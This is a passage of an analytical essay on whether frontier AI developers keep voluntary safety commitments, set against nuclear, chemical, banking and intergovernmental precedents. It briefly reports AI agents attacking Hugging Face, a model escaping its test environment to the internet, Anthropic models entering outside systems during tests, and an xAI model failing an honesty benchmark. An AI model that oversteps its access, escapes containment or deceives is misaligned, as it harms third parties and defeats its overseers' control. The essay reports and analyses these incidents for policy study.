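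The change seems to have had no legal consequences. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but Anthropic had written a separate, thinner document to satisfy that law, so it could still rewrite its voluntary policy. Gallagher notes that even breaching the legal requirement costs at most $1 million per violation. According to The National, Anthropic was expected to be worth $1.3 trillion or more at its November share listing.

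The rewrite is in some tension with the Seoul commitments, because Anthropic no longer promises to hold back every model whose severe risks exceed its thresholds. But Anthropic explained the change at length, as the Seoul text requires. No one is responsible for deciding whether the change went too far, and Anthropic remains a signatory. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect later, on 8 July, kept the appendix on competitors.

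### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework to let itself lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

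OpenAI's requirements differ from Anthropic's appendix mainly when nobody knows how careful a rival is. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it can confirm that the rival has been careless. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has strong evidence that its competitors are careful, or clear evidence that none is close. Suppose a Chinese developer releases a very capable model and publishes nothing about its safeguards. OpenAI would still have to keep its full safeguards, but Anthropic would not have to delay. This situation is likely to be common, since developers publish so little about their safeguards.

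OpenAI does not appear to have openly used the clause that lets it lower its safeguards. To do so, it would have to announce that it was lowering them, which would be embarrassing. A firm can avoid such an announcement if its rules are loose enough to interpret in its own favour.

### Releases that stretched the rules

Gallagher thinks this happened in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. She argues the classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its makers did not intend. OpenAI answered that its wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that can also work alone for long periods, an ability it says it cannot yet measure reliably. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both found the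 wording clear, but no outside body could settle the question before the release.

Google had a similar dispute in the same month. It had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". An updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had run more tests and found the updated version safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think users had already been getting this new model.

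xAI had a rule with a number in it. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, explaining that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%, just inside the limit.

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that looks for broken safety promises, so her list probably leans towards bad cases. Still, the companies mostly disputed what their rules required rather than what they had released. xAI's breach is the clearest because anyone can compare 71.9 with 50. OpenAI's wording was vaguer, which gave it a better defence.

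### The pauses of 2026

Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work they could have continued. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a model got out of its test environment and reached the open internet. The company halted training and testing of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident" that it had better safeguards, Israel National News reports. A spokesperson said the company expected more pauses. OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model, because the update did not meet the company's safety requirements.

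Public reports don't establish exactly when the paused training resumed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, written soon after the company's late-October filing, Zvi Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to a version 6.2, so OpenAI had probably moved on to a successor by then.

Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems during security tests that a partner had wrongly left connected to the internet. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company then suspended certain cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. For several weeks, Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error.

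In the autumn Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training a new model. It disclosed the delay on 26 October in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), the delay was more than a month and was meant to protect the company's technology from theft. Dario Amodei gave more detail in an essay on 30 November. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the start had moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety and security projects.

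Amodei also announced a new rule under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. He called this an experiment and proposed a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

### Would the firms have paused anyway?

A developer that has lost control of its agents has good reasons to pause, whatever it has promised. A second incident could bring lawsuits, frighten customers or damage the developer's systems. OpenAI already faced a class action over the attack on Hugging Face, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both companies. A pause after an accident is therefore weak evidence that a developer takes its commitments seriously.

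A pause after a serious accident can be weak evidence that a firm honours its safety commitments, because a firm that only protects itself may pause too. Suppose an observer thinks the two kinds of firm are equally likely, and that after an accident the first would pause 95% of the time and the second 90% (all figures here are invented). By Bayes' rule, seeing a pause raises the chance that the firm honours its commitments from 50% to just 51%. A delay without any accident would be stronger evidence. If the first kind of firm would choose one 40% of the time and the second 10%, seeing one would raise the chance from 50% to 80%.

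Anthropic's autumn delay may be a case of this, because Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. But better protection against theft also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, and the company had a reason to look responsible because it was about to sell shares. Tech Trenches' sceptical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or would see training begin. It still accepts that something was moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

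Even if Anthropic delayed for good reasons, it may not have been keeping a commitment. The autumn's work resembles the security goals in the February policy's roadmap, which include unusually ambitious research on protecting its systems. Anthropic describes these as public goals on which it will grade itself, and "not hard commitments".

Mythos raises the same difficulty. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held this model back from February to June and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months. For most of that time the company was under its new policy, which lacked the old pledge. The appendix's promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead may have applied to Mythos, but only if the company judged the model highly capable as the policy defines it. If it didn't, no published rule required the delay.

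GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best example of a firm keeping a safety commitment at a loss. OpenAI could have sold the model, but the model failed to meet a requirement the company had stated, and OpenAI had promised at Seoul to withhold models whose severe risks it could not control. That promise may not have been the only reason to withhold it, since customers might have sued over a model that failed its maker's own safety requirements. OpenAI also gave up only an improvement, because it could still sell the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

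### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders could judge such cases better if they had evaluators inside the companies. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman then promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

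An embedded evaluator could settle questions that an annual auditor might miss, such as whether Anthropic really planned to start training in November, but the companies would give up some secrecy.

Both companies were still making arrangements in October, and it is unclear how far either had got by December. In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law requiring all leading developers to have embedded evaluators. The pledge will become hard to keep when an evaluator wants to report something the company would rather keep quiet, and neither firm is known to have faced that yet.

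### What restraint costs

There seems to be no public estimate of how much money any of these pauses cost, but the prospectus shows why Anthropic might find a delay expensive. The company warned investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. If a model earns most of its money in six months, a six-week delay is nearly a quarter of that time.

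Anthropic also has to pay for much of its computing power even if it doesn't use it. Its minimum commitments include $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. The company told investors in an earlier draft of the prospectus that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

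These figures allow a very rough estimate. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which is a rate of about 19% every six weeks. If a delay pushed all the growth back by six weeks, revenue in a quarter of that size would be about $2.6 billion lower. This estimate is probably too high, because some growth comes from new customers for existing models, and chips that aren't training a new model can serve paying customers. It could also be too low, if customers who leave for a rival never come back.

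Investors did not seem alarmed. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. The rise can't be read as approval, because Anthropic was being added to a stock index that day, which forced some funds to buy. Anthropic's prospectus warns that safety might cost it revenue, but the warning doesn't show how much revenue it has lost. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share listings, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose long lists of risks before they go public.

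Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Not all of these violations concern safety, and the company expects the share to fall as its enforcement improves. But it continues to earn money from these customers while it investigates them, so it earns more when investigations take longer.

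Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, a claim Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, agrees that some of its choices were costly, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to firms based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he adds that other considerations forced several of the company's decisions.

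### How the three explanations fare

A firm should stay in an agreement and keep its promises, even at a real loss, if membership is worth more than what it would lose in any single episode. The firms did stay in, and some accepted losses. The pledge to admit evaluators also fits Keohane's argument that others trust a party more when they can see what it is doing. A damaged reputation would be expensive for Anthropic, since its five largest customers still provided about 21% of its revenue in the third quarter.

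However, the evidence doesn't link the losses to the agreements. Press reports of the pauses cite accidents, security and the companies' own standards, not anything the companies had signed at Seoul or the White House. There is also no sign that a customer or government tester threatened to treat either company worse for breaking a joint promise. The pauses suggest that reputation and legal risk matter to developers, but both would also matter to a firm that had never joined an agreement.

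The sceptics would expect firms to reinterpret or rewrite a promise as soon as it might constrain them. xAI's coding model fits this very well, and OpenAI's reading of its own rule fits if its critics are right about the wording. Anthropic's rewrite fits too, although a company that wanted only easy promises could more simply have kept the old pledge and defined the remaining safety levels so that it was sure to meet them. Anthropic says it considered this and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It drew a good deal of criticism for rewriting the pledge, which was the more open course.

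The sceptics have more trouble explaining GPT-6.1 Astra and the delays that no rule clearly required. They can answer that their account is about promises, and that a firm may hold back for its own reasons even while its promises commit it to little. That seems right to me for most of the pauses, but it leaves the sceptics with a narrower claim than that developers won't make sacrifices for safety.

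Both companies' policies make their restraint depend on what other developers do, as we would expect if firms hold back only while their rivals do. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. In February, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators.

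The firms' actions fit this explanation less well. Within eight months of Anthropic dropping its pledge, OpenAI paused twice and withheld a model, whereas under this explanation safeguards should have loosened. Anthropic then delayed its next model without asking anyone to match it. Hermle and Leicht's prediction that investors would make firms discard inconvenient policies also needs some adjustment for Anthropic, whose founders kept 50.1% of the votes when it sold shares. Investors can still refuse to lend or to buy more stock, but they can't easily replace the people who decide on a delay.

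Competition may affect how long a firm delays a release more than whether it delays one. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Anthropic could hold Mythos back for four months because it was ahead, and it expected to lose much of its lead by doing so. None of these cases involves a developer that held back a model for months while well behind its rivals.

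## How long voluntary agreements have lasted in other industries and among states

The oldest of the AI agreements dates from July 2023, so it is too early to know whether firms will still belong to it, or comply with it, in twenty years. Nuclear operators, chemical companies, banks and governments have run voluntary arrangements that are much older or have already ended. Their members mostly stayed for long periods, though for very different reasons, and often did little while they belonged.

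### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. None had left three decades later, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill.

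In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees attributes INPO's hold over its members to the shared accident risk that Trout also describes. That risk gave operators a reason to want an institute, but it gave a careless operator little reason to submit to one. Such an operator submits because INPO can put pressure on individual members.

INPO inspects each of the country's nuclear sites every two years (there were 66 around 2010). A team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They study the plant's data for two weeks, spend two weeks on site, and take another week or two to write their report. INPO's budget for 2010 was $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor.

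The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president meets privately with the chief executives of all the operators, 26 at the time, and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 means a shutdown, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes the chairman of a large power company, who called the chief executives' involvement the key to INPO's success.

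Leaving would also cost an operator money. The operators jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants. It reviews INPO's grades at least once a year and charges less for sites with better grades. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and the National Commission expected that the insurer's board would soon discuss ending the company's cover. Keohane's linked losses are usually hard to measure, but in this case an operator can measure part of them by the change in its insurance premiums.

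INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. INPO doesn't publish its grades, but it meets the regulator four times a year and reports serious problems at particular plants. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors found such problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, and the regulator ordered a shutdown. An INPO panel then criticised the company's plan for restarting the plant so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. The company stayed in INPO even though membership had become far more painful than those executives could have expected when they joined.

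Reactors became much more reliable, running about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% in the late 2000s. INPO's work doesn't explain all of this improvement, since the regulator also demanded more after the accident and operators earn more when their reactors run longer. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that some inspections lacked rigour and that an institute paid by the industry has a conflict of interest.

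Voluntary schemes have done worse where the regulator stepped back. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended it four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and others had failed to allow for a sharp fall in house prices. The Environmental Protection Agency held off regulating coal ash while American electricity companies had a voluntary plan for storing it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water.

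Like nuclear operators, AI developers have reason to fear one another's accidents, and there are fewer developers at the frontier than there were nuclear operators. But AI developers lack most of what makes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) hard to leave or ignore.

| | Nuclear operators in INPO | Leading AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Teams drawn largely from other operators' plants | An auditor that each firm hires for itself; at Anthropic and OpenAI, a promise of embedded evaluators |
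| Who learns the result | The heads of all the operators | The firm's own board committee |
| Insurance | A shared insurer that charges by grade and might drop a firm that left | No equivalent |
| Regulator | An agency that can close a plant | In the US, a voluntary review of new models; in the EU, an office that enforces the AI Act |
| Competition | Limited by regulation | Intense |

A shared insurer would fill one of these gaps. Trout thinks the best design would be a single specialised insurer that covered a few developers for catastrophes and was ideally owned by them. He does not expect one to appear unless the law requires developers to buy such cover.

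AI developers would find it harder to copy inspection by competitors. American nuclear plants use a small number of known designs, so a visiting engineer learns few secrets. An OpenAI researcher who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn a great deal that Anthropic wants to keep private. The head of the American agency for offshore drilling raised the same objection to creating a version of INPO for oil companies. Evaluators who don't work for any developer avoid this problem, but they lack the recent experience that INPO's visiting engineers have of running the same kind of operation they inspect.

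### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began for much the same reason as INPO but had no inspectors. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Responsible Care had started in Canada, and in 1989 the main American trade association made it a condition of membership.

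It asked for more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association the result, signed by the chief executive. A decade later the association had not expelled any member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

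King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked anyway. They used the toxic emissions reports that 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, had to file with the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated normal emissions for a plant's size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

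Members of Responsible Care were larger and better known than other firms and depended more on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. They also polluted more than comparable firms, and they reduced their pollution more slowly after the programme began. The difference in the rate of reduction was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, but few firms joined or left in those years, so that test rested on few cases. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme brought no visible improvement than that it made members worse. The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members could have cited real progress that the programme had not caused.

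Firms may join a voluntary programme because they are struggling to cut pollution, which would make the programme look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Suppose Dow Chemical joined because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant would then become a member for reasons unrelated to its own pollution, so researchers could compare it with a similar plant outside the programme. On average, membership still did not reduce pollution. In some versions of the calculation, members' air pollution rose by 7% to 9% relative to similar plants, about as much as the industry normally cut in a year.

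The results for accidents were better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership made accidents less likely. A plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and brings lawsuits, whereas legal emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, AI developers will probably take more care to keep promises that prevent an embarrassing breach of their own systems than promises that protect strangers from a model's misuse.

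Responsible Care required so little of its members that they had little reason to leave, and their number grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The firms that did leave looked much like those that stayed. Leaving the programme also meant leaving the trade association, which lobbied for the industry, so even a firm that disliked the programme might have thought it had too much to lose by leaving.

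Membership may have brought another benefit, because Responsible Care seems to have reduced the damage that members' accidents did to the rest of the industry. Earlier research had shown that one company's mistake can hurt its competitors. When a drug company recalled a product, for example, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1% as a group. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) looked for the same effect among chemical companies. An accident at one firm did more harm to the others after the industry's major crisis than before it, but the harm shrank again once Responsible Care existed.

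So the programme appears to have protected the industry's reputation without reducing its pollution. King and Lenox had noted that fishermen who overfish run out of fish, but a trade association can defend a shared reputation by "working to influence perception rather than the problem itself". Keohane's explanation and the sceptics' are therefore compatible, because an agreement can be valuable to its members and cost them little. But the programme also protected firms outside it, so this protection can't by itself explain why any particular member stayed.

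In 2002 the association changed the design. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports the industry's reply to its critics that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Both pollution studies use data from before this change, so neither can show whether outside checks reduced emissions or drove reluctant members away. An auditor who confirms that a company has a management system may still learn little about its emissions.

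Responsible Care before 2002 resembles the Seoul commitments, under which AI developers set their own thresholds and report on themselves. The White House accord, with its outside auditors, is closer to the later version of Responsible Care. But King and Lenox could check the chemical companies' claims only because the law made plants report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. There is no equally detailed public register for AI developers, so a similar study of them would be very hard to do.

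### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lasted less than five years. It began in April 2021 with 43 banks, under the finance arm of the United Nations Environment Programme. At its peak it had nearly 150 members with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). Members had promised to reach net zero emissions by 2050 in their operations and the business they financed, and to align their financing with the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C, according to Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*.

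Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in early December 2024. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase followed within about a month, and Canada's largest banks began to leave soon afterwards. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the terms, so that banks no longer had to align their lending with 1.5°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. On 27 August the steering group asked members to vote on ending membership and keeping only the alliance's guidance, which UNEP FI (2025) presented as the best way to continue supporting banks. Members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October.

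Political pressure fits the timing of the departures best. AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) dates the alliance's loss of members from Donald Trump's election victory in November 2024, and the American banks began to leave a month later. They had good reason to leave before the new administration took office, because many of its supporters attacked the alliance.

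Legal threats mattered too, though they don't explain the timing so well. Insurance Journal (2025) notes that some American lawmakers claimed that membership broke antitrust law. But the attorneys general of 19 states had already demanded documents from the same six American banks in October 2022, and all six stayed for another two years. The election probably made the threat more frightening, because the federal government might now join in.

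It is harder to tell how far the banks copied one another. Six left within about a month, which could reflect imitation or a shared response to the election result. The later departures of Canadian and European banks are better evidence of imitation, because Trump's government did not directly regulate most of those banks, although many had large American businesses to protect. Each exit also made the remaining members more conspicuous and the alliance less useful to them. The alliance was stable for years, then had a cluster of exits that easier terms did not reverse. This pattern resembles Williamson's model, in which cooperation has a high and a low level.

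The promises themselves do not seem to have been very burdensome. *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (TPI Centre, October 2025) reported that banks had made "little progress or weakened action on climate change". None of the banks assessed had committed to end all business dedicated to new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity. This evidence is indirect, because the centre assessed large banks in general and not only alliance members. Still, it suggests that the unexpected burden came mainly from being on the alliance's membership list, and much less from cutting emissions. A bank can use the guidance that replaced the alliance without appearing on any list.

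The banks' departure is hard to reconcile with the sceptics' view that firms stay because promises demand little of them. The banks could have stayed and quietly ignored their promise, as the chemical companies could, but they left once membership brought disadvantages of its own.

AI developers are in some ways closer to the banks than to the nuclear operators. Their agreement depends mostly on a few American companies, nobody can fine a firm for leaving, and private plaintiffs have already accused four developers of an illegal agreement. The American government currently likes companies to belong to the White House accord, but it came to dislike membership of the banking alliance. If a later administration dislikes the accord, or a court treats it as a cartel, the six signatories might leave as quickly as the six banks did. Unlike a bank whose client burns coal, however, a developer can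 have accidents of its own. If its agents break into another company's systems, it may end up in court, so it would have reason to continue some safety work after an agreement had ended.

### How often states leave

Losing one large member can seriously damage a voluntary agreement. A similar alliance of asset managers suspended its activities in early 2025, shortly after BlackRock, its largest member, left (ESG Dive, 2025). Such collapses are unusual among states. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) provides the most complete count, covering 532 organisations from 1909 onwards.

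States announced just over 400 withdrawals from international organisations between 1913 and 2022. In an average year, about 1.4% of organisations had at least one member announce that it was leaving. The chance that a particular member leaves is much smaller, roughly one in a thousand a year if organisations have 20 members on average (an assumption, for illustration). At that rate, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no exits in the combined 94 years that AI developers have spent in the White House and Seoul agreements. The absence of exits is therefore what we would expect if developers behaved like states, and it doesn't show that they are unusually committed.

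In earlier work they summarise, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that a state is more likely to leave an organisation when its preferences diverge from other members' and when other states have recently left. Exits also depend on how democratic the state and the organisation are, but nationalism did not predict them between 1975 and 2014. States rarely leave because they think the organisation no longer serves its purpose. The effect of earlier exits supports the view that members watch what the others do, though here too some states may have reacted to the same event rather than to each other.

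In about 40% of withdrawals, the state later rejoined. The United States withdrew from 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011 and rejoined six. One of these was UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, which it left in the 1980s and rejoined in 2003 after reforms. Leaving can therefore be a way for states to bargain, which makes exit and voice less distinct than Hirschman's terms suggest.

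Whether an exit endangers the organisation depends on who leaves:

| Who leaves | Risk that the organisation ends soon afterwards |
|---|---|
| Any member | No clear change |
| Several members at once | No clear change |
| A founding member | About five times as high |
| An economically powerful member | Much lower |

The result for founders is uncertain. The published estimate is compatible with a risk from about 1.4 to 20 times the normal level, and a founder's exit may be a result of decline rather than its cause. The United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council, did not sign its new treaty in 1982, and the council closed in 1990. But new technology had already reduced the demand for tin, and producers outside the council were flooding the market, so the council would probably have failed even if they had stayed.

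The result for powerful states needs even more caution. The estimate is so extreme that it probably reflects a lack of cases in which an organisation ended in the year after such an exit. Over a longer period, five of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member ended. Some organisations adapt, however. When the United States left the UN's industrial development agency in 1996, the agency lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and reorganised, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of those reforms.

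These findings are difficult to apply to AI because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are both founders and powerful members of almost everything they have joined. Many treaties also make a departing state wait a year or two, during which it keeps paying its dues and the other members can try to change its mind. The AI agreements have no such notice period, although one would be easy to add. No higher authority compels either states or developers to belong, and for both, outside inspection and penalties vary greatly from one agreement to another.

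### Agreements that outlive their usefulness

Of the 532 organisations, 136 had ended by 2014, but a member had announced a withdrawal from only about 7% of those. Counting withdrawals is evidently a poor way to tell whether an agreement is in trouble.

The usual definition also sets a low bar for survival. An organisation counts as alive unless its membership falls below three states, it dissolves its secretariat, or it goes ten years without a full meeting. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray looked instead at whether international economic organisations were still working towards their goals. Only about half were, while nearly four in ten were what she called zombies, which continued to operate but made little progress. She found that organisations were more likely to stay active if they could attract capable staff and had some freedom from their members.

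The White House commitments of 2023 have no staff, budget or meetings, so they have never met the political scientists' definition of an organisation. They could stay as they are for decades because nothing requires signatories to decide whether they still belong. The banks had to decide because politicians attacked them for their membership. The Frontier Model Forum, which employs people and publishes regularly, is closer to Gray's active organisations, but its members' safety promises are mostly in other documents.

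Promises made after an accident can also fade as people forget the accident. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, oil companies promised large sums for research on cleaning up spills. The National Commission found that the companies soon forgot these commitments "as memories dimmed", and when BP's well blew out in 2010, neither they nor the government had adequate plans. AI developers made many of their autumn 2026 pledges just after that summer's security incidents, and those pledges could fade in the same way if a few years pass without another incident.
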